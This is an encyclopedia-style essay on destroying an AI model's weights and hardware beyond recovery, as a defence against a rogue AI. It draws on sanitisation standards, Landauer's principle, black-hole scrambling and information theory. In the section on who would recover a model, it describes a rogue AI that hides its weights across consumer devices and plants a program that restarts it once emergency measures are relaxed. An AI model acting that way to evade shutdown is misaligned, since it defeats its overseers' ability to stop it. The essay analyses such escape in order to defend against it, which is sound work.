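# Irreversible destruction of data and hardware as a defence against a rogue AI

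## What has to be destroyed, and what counts as beyond recovery

Irreversible destruction of data and hardware is a proposed last defence against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. An AI model is a file of numbers stored on physical devices. In theory, destroying every device that holds the file, so thoroughly that nobody can read it back, eliminates the model permanently. The proposal draws on older subjects, including the disposal of secret records, the physics of information and the long debate over whether medicine could ever revive frozen human bodies. Writers on AI safety were discussing versions of it by 2013.

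### What a model is made of

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, consist mainly of weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Training software starts with random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the network predicts text well. The program that runs the model is short by comparison, and much of it is public, so anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

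The weights take up little storage space. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10^12 bits. Some developers use two bytes per weight and others use half a byte, which changes the total to 2 TB or 0.5 TB. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the top open models, whose weights anyone can download, at around 1 TB. One large disk drive can hold a dozen or more files of that size.

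A developer who follows ordinary practice has many copies of a model's weights before anything goes wrong. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during or after training, so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware fault. A mid-training checkpoint often includes extra bookkeeping data and can be several times larger than the weights alone. Barnett points out that frontier training also routinely puts many instances of the weights on different hardware.

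To run the model, a server copies the weights from storage into the memory of its accelerators, which are chips (such as GPUs) built for the arithmetic that AI models need. A 1 TB model is too big for the memory of one current chip, so engineers split it across several. As the model works, the same memory also holds its running state, meaning the text in view and the intermediate results computed from it. An agent, which is a model that software sets to work on a task over many steps, also saves notes, logs, code and passwords as ordinary files, sometimes on other people's machines.

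Accelerator memory and server memory hold the agent's running state and need power to keep it, though it doesn't always disappear as soon as the power is cut. Flash drives store data as trapped electric charge, hard disks and tape store it as patterns of magnetisation, and all three can keep it for a long time without power. A power cut therefore erases the agent's running state but leaves its weights and notes. Someone who reloads both can resume the agent more or less where it left off. Reloading the weights without the notes restores the same abilities and tendencies, but no record of what the agent was doing. The notes without the weights are only text, though a different model could read them and act on them.

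These media can be damaged in two ways. Fragmentation breaks a medium into pieces but leaves the recorded bits in each piece. Randomisation scrambles the physical states that encode the bits, which raises the medium's entropy (roughly, the number of microscopic arrangements it could be in, given what an observer knows). Enough heat randomises a disk platter by erasing its magnetic pattern, even if the platter keeps its shape. A hammer fragments the platter, which looks more destructive but may leave most of the data in the pieces.

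### Stopping a system, denying it hardware, erasing it

The forum essay *Environments for killing AIs* (2013) is an early attempt to define what it would mean to kill an AI. It describes a scenario in which several AIs on the internet have agreed to limit how fast they improve themselves. If one breaks the agreement, the others "kill" it, which the essay defines as depriving it of the ability to be a threat to them. This very broad definition covers cutting off the AI's resources, halting its processes, deleting every backup and physically destroying any machine it has ever touched. It even covers altering the AI's code, or threatening to do any of these things until it surrenders.

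That list mixes three aims that are better kept separate. Stopping a system means halting the processes that run it, and this succeeds even if an engineer could restart the system, as long as nobody does. Denying it hardware means keeping it away from computers that could run it at a useful speed. This has to last as long as the danger does, but the weights can stay intact on a disk in a vault. Erasing the system means leaving no copy of the weights that anyone could ever load again. Only erasure has to be irreversible, because a single later recovery undoes it.

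The essay proposed denying the rogue AI access to computers. It cited a 2012 Cisco estimate of about 1.2 internet-connected devices per person, but argued that most of these did not matter. If each office or campus network counts as one device, it suggested, there are about 1,000,000 "serious" ones to watch, and a rogue AI shut out of most of them would improve more slowly than its pursuers. The essay also warned that even wiping every computer on Earth at once might fail, since the AI could have paid an unwitting person to keep some data on CDs and run them on a set date. One reader replied that the scheme would therefore not kill the AI, because it would find another way back online. The reader is right about erasure, but the plan only requires keeping the AI weak, and a dormant copy surviving somewhere would not prevent that.

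Barnett notes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, now sit in relatively few large data centres, so denying a rogue AI hardware looks easier than it did when the worry was office computers. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. By Barnett's figures, a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on only a few.

Recent emergency plans mostly aim to stop a rogue AI from running and to deny it resources. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list emergency shutdown measures in an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The first is to find the physical machines that a rogue AI is running on, for instance through its IP address, and switch them off. Others would slow the AI's spread through identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms. As last resorts they name shutting down parts of the electrical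 grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and "pervasive cyber weapons", but they are unsure whether any of this could shut down a system that had spread widely over personal computers. None of the listed measures targets stored weights.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into containment, which cuts the AI off from the data centres, networks and power it depends on, and threat neutralisation, which must follow before anyone lifts the containment. An AI may survive containment, and he warns that if the authorities restore power and networks without neutralising it, they will be roughly back where they started. His surest method is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing infrastructure outright would also give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he thinks governments are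 unlikely to go that far unless the damage was nearly existential. The kill-switch bills of 2026 are part of the same shift towards emergency planning. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and prefers that nobody train a catastrophically dangerous model in the first place.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Anyone who does want erasure has to decide how final it must be. The weakest standard, used by people who dispose of old computers, is that the data be *beyond known laboratory methods* of recovery. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the US government's standard guide, defines sanitisation as a process that makes access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". According to the software vendor Jetico, data "cleared" under the guide should resist simple recovery software, while the "purge" and "destroy" methods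 should defeat even state-of-the-art laboratory techniques.

However, the state of the art in data recovery will improve. Chandramouli and Hibbard also state in their July 2025 draft that they do not try to forecast future storage media. That is reasonable in a manual for office managers, because payroll records lose most of their value to a thief within a few years. But debris from the drives that stored a dangerous model may still be in a landfill when much better microscopes become available.

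A stricter meaning is *beyond any method that anyone could feasibly build*. The clearest statement comes from Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, who was writing about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Doctors' criteria for death have shifted with each advance in treatment, and Merkle wanted a criterion that would stay fixed. Under his criterion, a person is dead when the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that recovering them is no longer possible in principle. He proposed this in 1992 and restates it on a later web page, *Information-Theoretic Death*. If someone could still infer the original state from what remains, the person is not dead, even if the remains look badly damaged.

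Merkle explained the idea with computers, so it applies readily to AI. A computer that falls from a seventh-floor window stops working, but its data remain in the magnetisation of the disk. Merkle (1994), in *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, compares clinical death to switching a computer off and information-theoretic death to dissolving it in acid. His method for certain destruction, which he notes is also common practice for classified documents, is to "burn the structure and stir the ashes". Burning randomises the structure, whereas the fall at most fragments it. Stirring matters too, because it removes the information about where everything was.

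The test is hard to pass because Merkle assumed a very capable recoverer, meaning whoever tries to restore what someone else has destroyed, whether a person, a state or another AI. In the longer version of his argument, printed in the magazine Cryonics (1994), he asks what the most powerful repair technology likely to emerge over perhaps a few centuries could do, and he assumes that it could examine and move single atoms. Such a recoverer would not need every bit to be intact. Merkle likens damage to encryption and repair to codebreaking. A codebreaker tries a solution on the message and checks whether the result has the uneven letter frequencies of real English, which works because language is redundant. Something similar might work for weights, since a recoverer could load a guessed reconstruction and check whether the model's output makes sense.

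The strictest meaning is *beyond recovery in principle*, even for an observer with no practical limits. This standard is hard to meet because the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete record of the ashes, the smoke and the escaping heat and light would in principle determine what burned. Merkle knew this, but pointed out that reversibility strictly applies only in a closed system, and that thermal noise from the rest of the world is out of reach for anyone trying to recover the original. Although his criterion contains the words "in principle", he counts cremation as final, so he cannot mean that no information survives anywhere in the universe. He means that no technology consistent with known physics could recover the original from what is left, which is the strictest standard that burning could hope to meet. *Information-Theoretic Death* says that the claim of irreversibility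 rests on projections of what technology could ever do, and would need revision if, say, some kind of time travel turned out to be feasible.

The burden of proof changes when the criterion is applied to AI instead of frozen brains. Merkle collects stories of misplaced confidence in destruction and secrecy, such as the simple substitution cipher, which people once thought unbreakable, and the Enigma machine, which German scientists trusted. He concludes that doctors should be slow to declare a frozen patient lost. A defender who wants a model gone has to take the same stories as a warning to treat doubtful remains as recoverable.

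Brains and AI models also differ in the number of copies. The *Cryonics* article quotes a very rough estimate that the human cerebral cortex could store 10^13 bits, or 1.25 TB, which is close to the size of a trillion-weight model. But a brain exists in only one copy, so there is no backup if it burns.

### Who would do the recovering

Forensic recovery may matter only when every usable copy of the AI is gone and someone or something capable of recovering it remains. An AI with no running copy cannot restore itself. If another copy is running, or sits on a readable disk, recovery is unnecessary, because copying a file is vastly easier than rebuilding one from shards. If this is right, most of the effort should go into finding copies, and destroying any particular disk thoroughly is secondary.

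Gruetzemacher describes a case in which a rogue AI returns because the defenders missed a copy of its weights. Before its capture, the AI splits the weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program with the passwords to reach them. The program monitors news and other communications for signs that governments are relaxing their emergency measures. It then assembles the pieces and starts the model with a prompt that the AI wrote in advance. The restored system would probably be very slow, but it would have some information about why it lost the first time. From outside, this would look exactly like a destroyed AI restoring itself, but all the weights had survived on the devices, and no laboratory work was needed to recover them. The case therefore doesn't refute the first step, but it shows how easily defenders could be mistaken about whether they had destroyed every copy.

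The word "usable" is a weak point, because a copy that no longer works may still be repairable. Suppose the defenders find and wipe a third of those consumer devices. The rest no longer hold a working model, but they hold much of one, and someone who also had damaged drives from the original data centre might be able to fill in the gaps. Old checkpoints and related models could also help. So when only partial copies survive, the quality of the destruction at each site matters again.

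A developer might try to recover a destroyed model because it cost a fortune, and a state might do so because it wants a capability that its rivals had agreed to give up. But anyone able to read a terabyte out of rubble could perhaps train a comparable model for less. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, so somebody who merely wants a powerful AI would soon have little reason to attempt recovery.

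That reply fails in two situations. First, after a campaign of hardware denial, the tens of thousands of chips needed for training may no longer exist or may be under guard, while the few needed to run a recovered model are much easier to hide. Recovering the old model from the rubble is then easier than training a new one. Second, some recoverers, such as another AI with the same goals or a human follower, would want this particular AI and its goals, which a new training run would not reproduce. They can also wait. Merkle observed that frozen tissue keeps for so long that the date at which repair technology arrives hardly matters. The same is partly true of debris that still holds recorded bits, at least for as long as the medium lasts.

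How thorough the destruction must be therefore depends on who might try to recover the data. Against a thief or a former employee with a commercial laboratory, the sanitisation standard is probably enough. Against a state that can work on the problem for decades, or an AI better at physics than its opponents, only Merkle's criterion gives much assurance. No adversary that a defender has reason to plan for could reconstruct the data from heat and light already leaving the atmosphere, even if this is possible in principle.

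## What physics allows: heat, reversibility and scattered information

Erasing information from any kind of memory must release at least a certain amount of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived this limit in 1961. The heat is far too little to hinder anyone who wants to destroy a model. The derivation matters more than the amount, because it implies that erased information passes into the surroundings, where a good enough observer might in principle still find it.

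### The least heat that erasure can cost

The simplest memory is a particle in a double well, which has two dips with a barrier between them. The left dip stands for 0 and the right dip for 1. Heat from the surroundings, at temperature T, keeps the particle jiggling, but the barrier is high enough that it rarely crosses. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) uses this picture to explain Landauer's result.

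Suppose nobody knows which dip the particle is in, so each has probability 1/2. The entropy of W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), so the memory has entropy k ln 2. A reset then forces the particle into the left dip, wherever it began. Only one state is now possible, and the memory's entropy has fallen to k ln 1, which is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain it as heat, and a quantity of heat Q absorbed at temperature T adds entropy Q/T. The heat released per bit is therefore at least

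Q = kT ln 2.

This is the Landauer bound. Plenio and Vitelli reach the same figure in *The physics of forgetting* with a box containing a single molecule. An experimenter removes the partition in the middle and uses a piston to push the molecule into one half. Compressing a one-molecule gas to half its volume takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which ends up as heat outside the box.

At 300 K, about room temperature, Landauer's bound is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. A 1 TB model has 8 × 10^12 bits, so resetting it must release at least 2.3 × 10^-8 joules of heat, roughly the energy needed to lift a milligram by two millimetres. Physical destruction uses far more energy than this minimum. Heating a 20-gram glass disk by 600 °C takes about 10,000 joules, some 4 × 10^11 times as much, but a kitchen kettle supplies that in a few seconds. Energy therefore doesn't limit the destroyer, though the same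 bound does limit a codebreaker who has to try an enormous number of encryption keys.

Even this tiny cost applies only to resetting. A destroyer has no need for a disk full of zeros, since a disk full of noise is just as useless to a recoverer. Charles Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, describes what happens when the barrier beside a known bit disappears. The particle wanders into twice the space it had before, and the entropy rises by k ln 2 without anyone doing any work, just as it does when a gas leaks into an empty chamber. Randomising known data therefore has no minimum energy cost. The same conclusion follows from a general form of the bound that Bérut and colleagues give for resets that sometimes fail. If a reset puts an unknown bit into the chosen state with probability p, the least average heat is

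kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

This equals the full Landauer bound when p = 1 and zero when p = 1/2, where both final states are equally likely.

Bennett also points out that erasing one of two copies known to be identical is reversible, because a machine can subtract one copy from the other and later add it back. In principle, this releases no heat. A defender who wipes a model from many disks therefore has to release the minimum heat set by Landauer's principle only when erasing the last copy.

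### Two measurements of the bound

Bérut and colleagues held a silica bead two micrometres across in water with a laser beam that switched rapidly between two spots about one micrometre apart. This created a double well in which the bead's position stored one bit. At high laser power the barrier between the spots was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have crossed it about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser for one second until the barrier fell to about 2.2 kT, then moved the whole water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards the 0 side. They then stopped moving the cell and raised the barrier again. A fast camera tracked the bead, and the team calculated the heat from its path over a few hundred runs at each setting.

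The mean heat released fell as the push became slower and gentler. The fitted curve levels off at 0.72 kT for very slow erasures, close to the theoretical bound of 0.693 kT, while a ten-second push releases about twice the bound on average. Some individual runs released less heat than the bound, and some absorbed heat from the water, because the bound applies only to the average.

The erasure never succeeded in more than about 95% of runs, because the bead could slip back while the barrier was rising. The headline average includes only the runs in which the bead was on the correct side when the push ended, which could make the result look better than it was. But in one set of runs with only 80% success, the average over every run was 0.26 kT, still above the 0.19 kT that the general formula gives for a reset with that success rate.

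Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested the bound on magnetic bits, which are much closer than a bead in water to the bits on a hard disk. They made an array of flat nickel-iron magnets, each less than 100 nanometres across, that tend to point one way or the other along a single axis. A magnetic field across that axis removed the barrier between the two states, and a field along the axis then drove every magnet into the "1" state. The team bounced a laser off about 10,000 magnets at a time to track their magnetisation while the fields slowly changed, and worked out the energy loss from the difference in area between two magnetisation curves.

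Five trials at 300 K gave an average of 6.09 ± 1.43 zeptojoules per bit (a zeptojoule is 10^-21 joules), and a separate set at 300 to 400 K gave 4.2 ± 0.9. The bound is 2.9 at 300 K. Hong and colleagues call their results consistent with it to within two standard deviations. That is true of the second set, but the first average is slightly more than two standard deviations above the bound. They attribute most of the excess to magnets misaligned by about one degree. The experiment is good evidence that magnetic erasure can come close to the bound, but weaker evidence for the bound's exact value.

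The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* lists further tests with single electrons near 0.1 K and with a trapped ion. In another experiment it cites, a logically reversible operation, which loses no information, released only 0.01 kT of heat, far below the Landauer bound. This fits the idea that the heat comes from losing information rather than from computing itself.

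This did not surprise most physicists. Frank (2018) argues in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* that the bound follows from statistical mechanics more than a century old. Some philosophers of physics have objected that the principle therefore adds nothing to the second law, and Bennett considers this the objection with the most merit. The dispute has no practical bearing on destroying data, because the bound is so low that it would not matter even if it were a thousand times higher.

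### Where the information goes

As far as physicists know, the microscopic laws of nature are one-to-one, meaning that in an isolated system each exact state leads to exactly one later state, and two different states never merge into one. If two drives are identical except that one holds the weights and the other holds zeros, and both burn in identical furnaces, the exact final states of the ash, smoke and radiation have to differ. The paper *Algorithmic Entropy and Landauer's Principle Link Microscopic System Behaviour* quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd as saying that the information in an erased bit "has to go somewhere". It can move to another bit, where it is still readable, or into the motion of molecules, which raises the entropy.

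Frank explains that under one-to-one laws, entropy never rises for an observer who knows the laws exactly and can track every particle. In his example, a system has three possible states, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the observer knows how each state will change, the same three probabilities simply move to three new states. But if the observer can't tell whether everything will shift up a place or down a place, the probabilities spread over four states and the entropy increases by 0.26k, which measures what the observer has lost track of.

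"Reversible" has a second meaning in thermodynamics, but this kind of reversibility does not by itself make erased data recoverable. An erasure that reaches the Landauer bound exactly is thermodynamically reversible because it moves entropy without creating any. Bérut and colleagues simulated running their erasure backwards, starting from a bead in the 0 well. The bead ended in the 1 well 16% of the time when they reversed a 5-second push, and 43% of the time when they reversed a 30-second push. The odds approach an even split as the process slows, so reversing a perfect erasure returns a random bit, whatever the original was. To get the original bit back, the experimenter would also have to retrieve the exact motions that the bead imparted to the water.

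Fire spreads information much more widely, and part of it leaves as light. In *On burning a lump of coal*, Alonso-Serrano and Visser (2015) calculate that a photon of energy E from a furnace at temperature T carries away entropy E/T. The average photon has energy 2.70 kT, so its entropy is 2.70k, or about 3.9 bits, with a standard deviation of 2.5 bits. Since burning obeys reversible laws, an equal amount of information must exist in the correlations between photons. An instrument that records only the spectrum captures none of this information, because the spectrum depends only on the temperature.

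At 3.9 bits each, about 2 × 10^12 photons could carry a terabyte. One square metre of surface at room temperature emits that many in around 50 trillionths of a second. The radiation from a burning drive could therefore easily carry the weights, but nearly all the information in it describes the state of the hot matter, and the information about the weights is mixed in with that.

In *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers someone who burns the only piece of paper that holds a secret. He knows of no existing or seriously imaginable technology that could reconstruct the secret from the ash. The second law of thermodynamics wouldn't strictly forbid it, since entropy can fall in one region if it rises at least as much elsewhere, but it would take "a staggering level of control" over everything in the region. Because the microscopic laws of physics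 are reversible, he doesn't rule out that a civilisation in the very distant future might manage it.

One of Aaronson's readers objected that nobody needs to unburn the paper physically, because it would be enough to measure the final state and simulate the fire in reverse. Aaronson agreed, but replied that having detectors accurate enough to do this would amount to complete control of the region anyway. Realistically, he added, an observer measures only part of the final state. Chaos will then often make the secret unrecoverable however much computing power the observer has, because the measured part doesn't contain the secret.

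### How much of the debris an observer needs

Aaronson made a rough estimate of how much of the scattered information an observer needs. Suppose N unknown bits describing the past are thoroughly and chaotically mixed, and the observer later gains M bits of information about them by examining the present. By his estimate, M must come within a small constant of N before the observer learns anything about one particular bit. Each new bit of evidence halves the number of possible pasts, but those that remain are about equally divided between pasts where that particular bit is 0 and pasts where it is 1, until only a few are left.

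A toy model makes this exact. The past consists of N unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each observation reveals the parity of a random subset, meaning whether the subset contains an even or odd number of 1s. With three bits, an observer might learn that x1 + x2 is odd and x2 + x3 is even. Two pasts fit, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and they differ in all three bits. If the observer also learns that x1 + x2 + x3 is odd, only (1, 0, 0) fits.

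M independent equations determine a chosen bit only if some combination of them cancels out every other bit. Not counting the empty combination, M equations have 2^M − 1 combinations, and each is equally likely to be any of the 2^N − 1 possible parities. The chance that one of them isolates the chosen bit is (2^M − 1)/(2^N − 1), or about 2^-(N − M). With N = 1,000 and M = 990, the observer has eliminated all but 1,024 of the 2^1000 possible pasts, yet has only about one chance in a thousand of knowing the chosen bit. Otherwise, both values of the bit are still equally likely. Computers can solve parity equations easily, so the observer is limited by missing evidence rather than computing power.

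Smashing a disk gives far less protection than this, because an observer who reads 99% of the pieces gets 99% of the data. The threshold applies only to the extent that the medium's bits have mixed with one another and with their surroundings. A platter that melts on one side may lose the data there beyond recovery and keep the rest. Aaronson adds that reconstruction may also take less computation where mixing is incomplete.

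Mixing alone is not enough. In *Black holes as mirrors*, Hayden and Preskill (2007) imagine that Alice wants to destroy her diary but fears Bob, a forensic scientist who can restore burned pages from ashes and smoke. She throws the diary into a black hole, which slowly gives off radiation. In their first, deliberately unrealistic model, the diary is a string of k bits and the black hole is a much longer string that Bob already knows. The black hole scrambles the combined string by a rule Bob knows, then releases it bit by bit.

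Bob needs only slightly more than k bits to read the diary. There are 2^k possible diaries, and after he has received s bits, each wrong one has a 2^-s chance of matching them, so his chance of being misled is at most 2^(k − s). For a 1 TB model, 20 bits beyond the first 8 × 10^12 would make that chance less than one in a million. Scrambling spreads the diary so evenly that almost any sufficiently large part of the output is enough to recover it. It therefore works as an excellent error-correcting code, preserving information that Alice wanted to make unrecoverable.

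This agrees with Aaronson's estimate if N includes everything about the past that the observer doesn't know. The diary's contents were all that Bob didn't know, but a real recoverer also wouldn't know the random thermal motion of the disk's atoms before the fire. The standard entropy of silica glass implies that a 20-gram glass disk at room temperature has roughly 10^24 bits of thermal disorder, more than 10^11 times the size of the model. After thorough mixing, the recoverer would need evidence about nearly all of this disorder, as well as about the air and fuel, to learn one chosen bit. Heat protects the destroyer mainly by mixing the data with a vast amount of unrecorded noise. Redundancy within a model can make the data's contribution to N much smaller than the file, but this hardly changes a total of 10^24.

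The random-scrambling model is also idealised. Hayden and Preskill note that most possible scramblings would take an immensely long time to compute, so those that happen quickly in nature may be far from typical. They also assume that Bob has a codebook of every possible diary, which could never exist for a file of appreciable length. The threshold is therefore a reliable guide for ash and hot gas, where mixing is violent, but a poor guide for scrap.

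### A different threshold for quantum systems

Atoms and photons obey quantum mechanics, which changes the threshold. Hayden and Preskill find that if Alice drops k qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) into a young black hole, Bob can recover no information about them from its radiation until the hole has radiated away half of its original entropy, even if he knows the hole's initial state perfectly. After that, the information emerges quickly. If Alice drops her qubits into a hole already past the halfway point, and Bob has collected all of its earlier radiation, he needs only slightly more than k further qubits of radiation to recover them.

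The difference comes from what it means for Bob to "know" the starting state. In the classical model, he has a perfect record of it. In the quantum model, he needs a system entangled with the black hole, which he can get only by collecting more than half of what comes out. Aaronson states as a general rule that, after thorough mixing, an observer learns basically nothing about the past qubits without measuring at least half of all the qubits that were mixed, even if these vastly outnumber the qubits in the secret.

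This result is more useful for destroying information than the classical one. A powerful enough computer can work out everything about a classical system if its starting state and laws are fully known, whereas a quantum system can become random to everyone nearby just because more than half of it has escaped.

The results still depend on the kind of mixing. *Free fermionic black holes as polarised mirrors* (2026) repeats the thought experiment with random dynamics of free fermions, which are particles that don't interact with each other. Fast recovery fails, and some kinds of information come out much more slowly than others. A burning disk drive matches neither model closely. The halfway rule shows how much of a well-mixed system an observer must be missing to learn nothing, but nobody has measured the threshold for a real fire.

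### Radiation that nobody can catch

Heat leaves the Earth all the time. In the lecture slides *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past*, Bennett (2009) accepts that burning a book destroys no information in principle, but argues that much of the evidence soon leaves the planet for good.

Bennett compares how much information leaves the Earth with how much is stored on it. Each square metre of the Earth radiates about 300 watts into the sky, which at 300 K carries away about 10^30 bits of entropy a year. He estimates that new rock, the most durable natural record, captures about 10^22 bits per square metre per year in its atomic structure. (His inputs give a figure nearer 10^23, but the conclusion is the same.) Heavy users of digital devices together record about 10^21 bits a year worldwide. The outflow is so much larger than the storage that most details of the past cannot stay on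 Earth. Catching up with the radiation would require travelling faster than light, so Bennett calls such information "classical but escaped".

Aaronson suggests that a far-future civilisation could surround the Earth, or perhaps the solar system, with perfect reflectors and collect all the outgoing radiation. Bennett agrees that planned reflection could return specific orderly signals, such as old television broadcasts. But fully thermal radiation spreads the information about any one item so widely that the mirrors would have to send back most of the radiation, and the Earth would badly overheat. The mirrors would also have to be in place before the fire.

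Heat released deep underground could stay there for perhaps half a million years, because the vibrations of atoms throughout the Earth's interior hold about a million times as much entropy as the planet radiates in a year. Bennett doubts that this would preserve any usable record. The vibrations are largely entangled with radiation that has already left the Earth, and almost nothing can be learned from a minority share of a thoroughly mixed system. For the same reason, he rejects the idea that ordinary rock, as it forms, keeps an accidental surveillance video of the Earth's surface, even though it would have more than enough capacity.

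The main objection is that large-scale facts leave copies in many places. Light bouncing off a raindrop's crater, for example, carries away copies of the crater's position, a process physicists call quantum Darwinism. One of Aaronson's readers observed that the more macroscopic a piece of information is, the more microscopic copies of it exist and the less likely it is that all of them will be lost. Bennett accepts this for some facts. One of his categories is information so widely distributed that nobody could erase every copy. Another is things that survive on Earth although no one can find them, such as gold rings dropped into the Venice lagoon over several centuries. A buried platter with its magnetic pattern intact belongs in this second category. Bennett nevertheless concludes in his summary *Entanglement, Decoherence, and the fate of Jimmy Hoffa* that most macroscopic information about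 the past, such as the pattern of last week's raindrops, is impermanent.

Model weights can escape more easily than they can survive by accident. No light falls on the bits inside a closed drive, so few accidental copies arise, apart from faint electrical and thermal traces when a machine reads them. Anyone trying to destroy the weights has to worry about the copies that engineers and software make deliberately. Bennett's half-serious instructions for disposing of Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader who disappeared in 1975, address both physical traces and copies. Bennett says the killer should cremate the body, let the smoke and heat escape, dissolve the ashes and pour the liquid into the sea. The killer should also tell nobody and arrange his own cremation, so that no trace of his memory survives.

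### When lost order has come back

Experimenters have reversed some processes that look irreversible. The best-known example is the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn reported in 1950. Hydrogen nuclei in a liquid behave like tiny magnets, and a radio pulse can set them turning in step around a magnetic field, which produces a measurable signal. The field is never perfectly even, so some nuclei turn slightly faster than others. They soon point in different directions and the signal disappears, as if the original order were lost. A second pulse then flips the pattern, so that the faster nuclei are behind the slower ones by exactly as much as they had been ahead. After a delay equal to the first, the nuclei line up again and the signal returns as an echo.

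The experimenter doesn't need to know how fast each nucleus turns. One uniform pulse reverses the effect for all of them, provided that each keeps turning at its own steady rate. Collisions and random movement through the uneven field change those rates, so the echo weakens as the wait grows longer and eventually vanishes. The method therefore depends on the experimenter acting early, the system barely interacting with anything else, and the disorder having one simple cause that the experimenter can reverse. A fire meets none of these conditions. Its molecules collide billions of times a second, no pulse reverses all their motions together, and much of its light has escaped before anyone could try.

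Cooked egg white is a more ordinary case. When a reader cited research on unscrambling eggs, Aaronson noted that the method restored some of the proteins to their proper shape but not to their original positions. A protein's shape depends mainly on its chemical sequence, which ordinary cooking leaves largely intact, so the information needed to refold it was still there, but there was no such record of where each molecule had been.

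## How much of a model must be lost before it cannot be rebuilt

A hot enough fire mixes a model's bits with the random motion of everything around them, but most damage is milder and leaves part of the file readable. To work out how much must be destroyed, it helps to treat destruction as a noisy channel, an idea Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to describe telephone lines and radio links. The original weights W are the input, the damage is the noise, and the remains Y are the output. Anyone trying to rebuild the model has to infer W from Y alone.

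### What no recoverer can get around

The entropy of the weights, H(W), measures in bits how uncertain the recoverer is before looking at the remains. If the weights could take various values w with probabilities p(w), then

H(W) = −Σ p(w) log2 p(w).

For a file of N bits, H(W) is at most N, and it equals N only if every possible file is equally likely. H(W|Y) is the uncertainty left after the recoverer has examined the remains. The difference is the mutual information, the number of bits that the remains still reveal about the original:

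I(W;Y) = H(W) − H(W|Y).

If damage erases 30% of a file of random bits and the recoverer can see which ones are missing, the file retains 0.7 bits of information per original bit. Undetectably flipping a share p of the bits is worse, because the recoverer has to doubt every bit. The file then retains 1 − h(p) bits of information per original bit, where h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p). Flipping 11% of the bits destroys half the information, and flipping 50% destroys all of it.

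The recoverer may also have side information S, meaning anything outside the remains that helps to rebuild the original. Whatever method the recoverer uses, the result is a reconstruction Ŵ that depends on W only through Y and S. Someone who already has Y and S therefore learns nothing more about W by seeing Ŵ as well, so Ŵ alone cannot reveal more than Y and S do:

I(W;Ŵ) ≤ I(W;Y,S).

By the data-processing inequality, no recoverer, however intelligent, can extract more information about a lost model than is contained in the surviving data and any side information, S. A more intelligent recoverer may find information that others would miss. It can also guess missing bits, but the chance of guessing 100 random bits correctly is about 1 in 10^30. In practice the weak point is S, because it includes any backup the defenders have forgotten, and the inequality does not rule out rebuilding the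 model from that backup.

Anyone rebuilding a model would rarely need the exact file, because a slightly different model that behaves the same way would do. Rate-distortion theory, also Shannon's, covers this case by defining R(D) as the smallest mutual information between original and reconstruction that allows an average distortion of D or less. *Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (2018) uses the theory to derive a lower bound on the bits needed to describe a neural network. *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (2021) measures distortion by the change in a network's outputs. This suits the problem better than measuring the change in its weights, since different weights can produce the same outputs. The standard theory averages over many possible models, whereas a defender has one particular model to destroy. For a single model, *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*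 (2024) uses a related quantity, the fewest bits that specify any set of weights whose loss (error on the training task) stays within a chosen margin.

A working substitute is therefore out of reach from the remains when

I(W;Y,S) < R(D),

where D is the worst quality that the recoverer would accept. The converse doesn't hold. Remains that carry more than R(D) bits may carry the wrong ones, or extracting them may take more computation than anyone has. D also has to measure likeness to this particular model. If it measured only test scores, somebody could meet it with a newly trained model that owed nothing to W.

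### How few bits a working model needs

R(D) can be far smaller than the file. Engineers already shrink models by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 2 reduces its possible values from 65,536 to four. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of large open models at 2 to 3 bits per weight as common. The simplest methods lose noticeable accuracy below 3 or 4 bits. On the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, the paper's method at 2 bits scored more than 4 percentage points higher than the best earlier method of its type, and within 2 points of a more complex method. The paper also claims nearly lossless low-bit versions of Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion weights.

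A model compressed to one bit per weight can still predict text. Researchers often measure this ability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens (word fragments) the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025) reports a perplexity of 6.11 on Wikipedia text for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 at an average of one bit per weight, and 7.83 for the 7-billion-weight version. A 1 TB model with a trillion weights would need 250 GB at 2 bits per weight and 125 GB at 1 bit. Models of other sizes already work at these levels of compression, so the minimum for a crude substitute is probably no higher than these figures.

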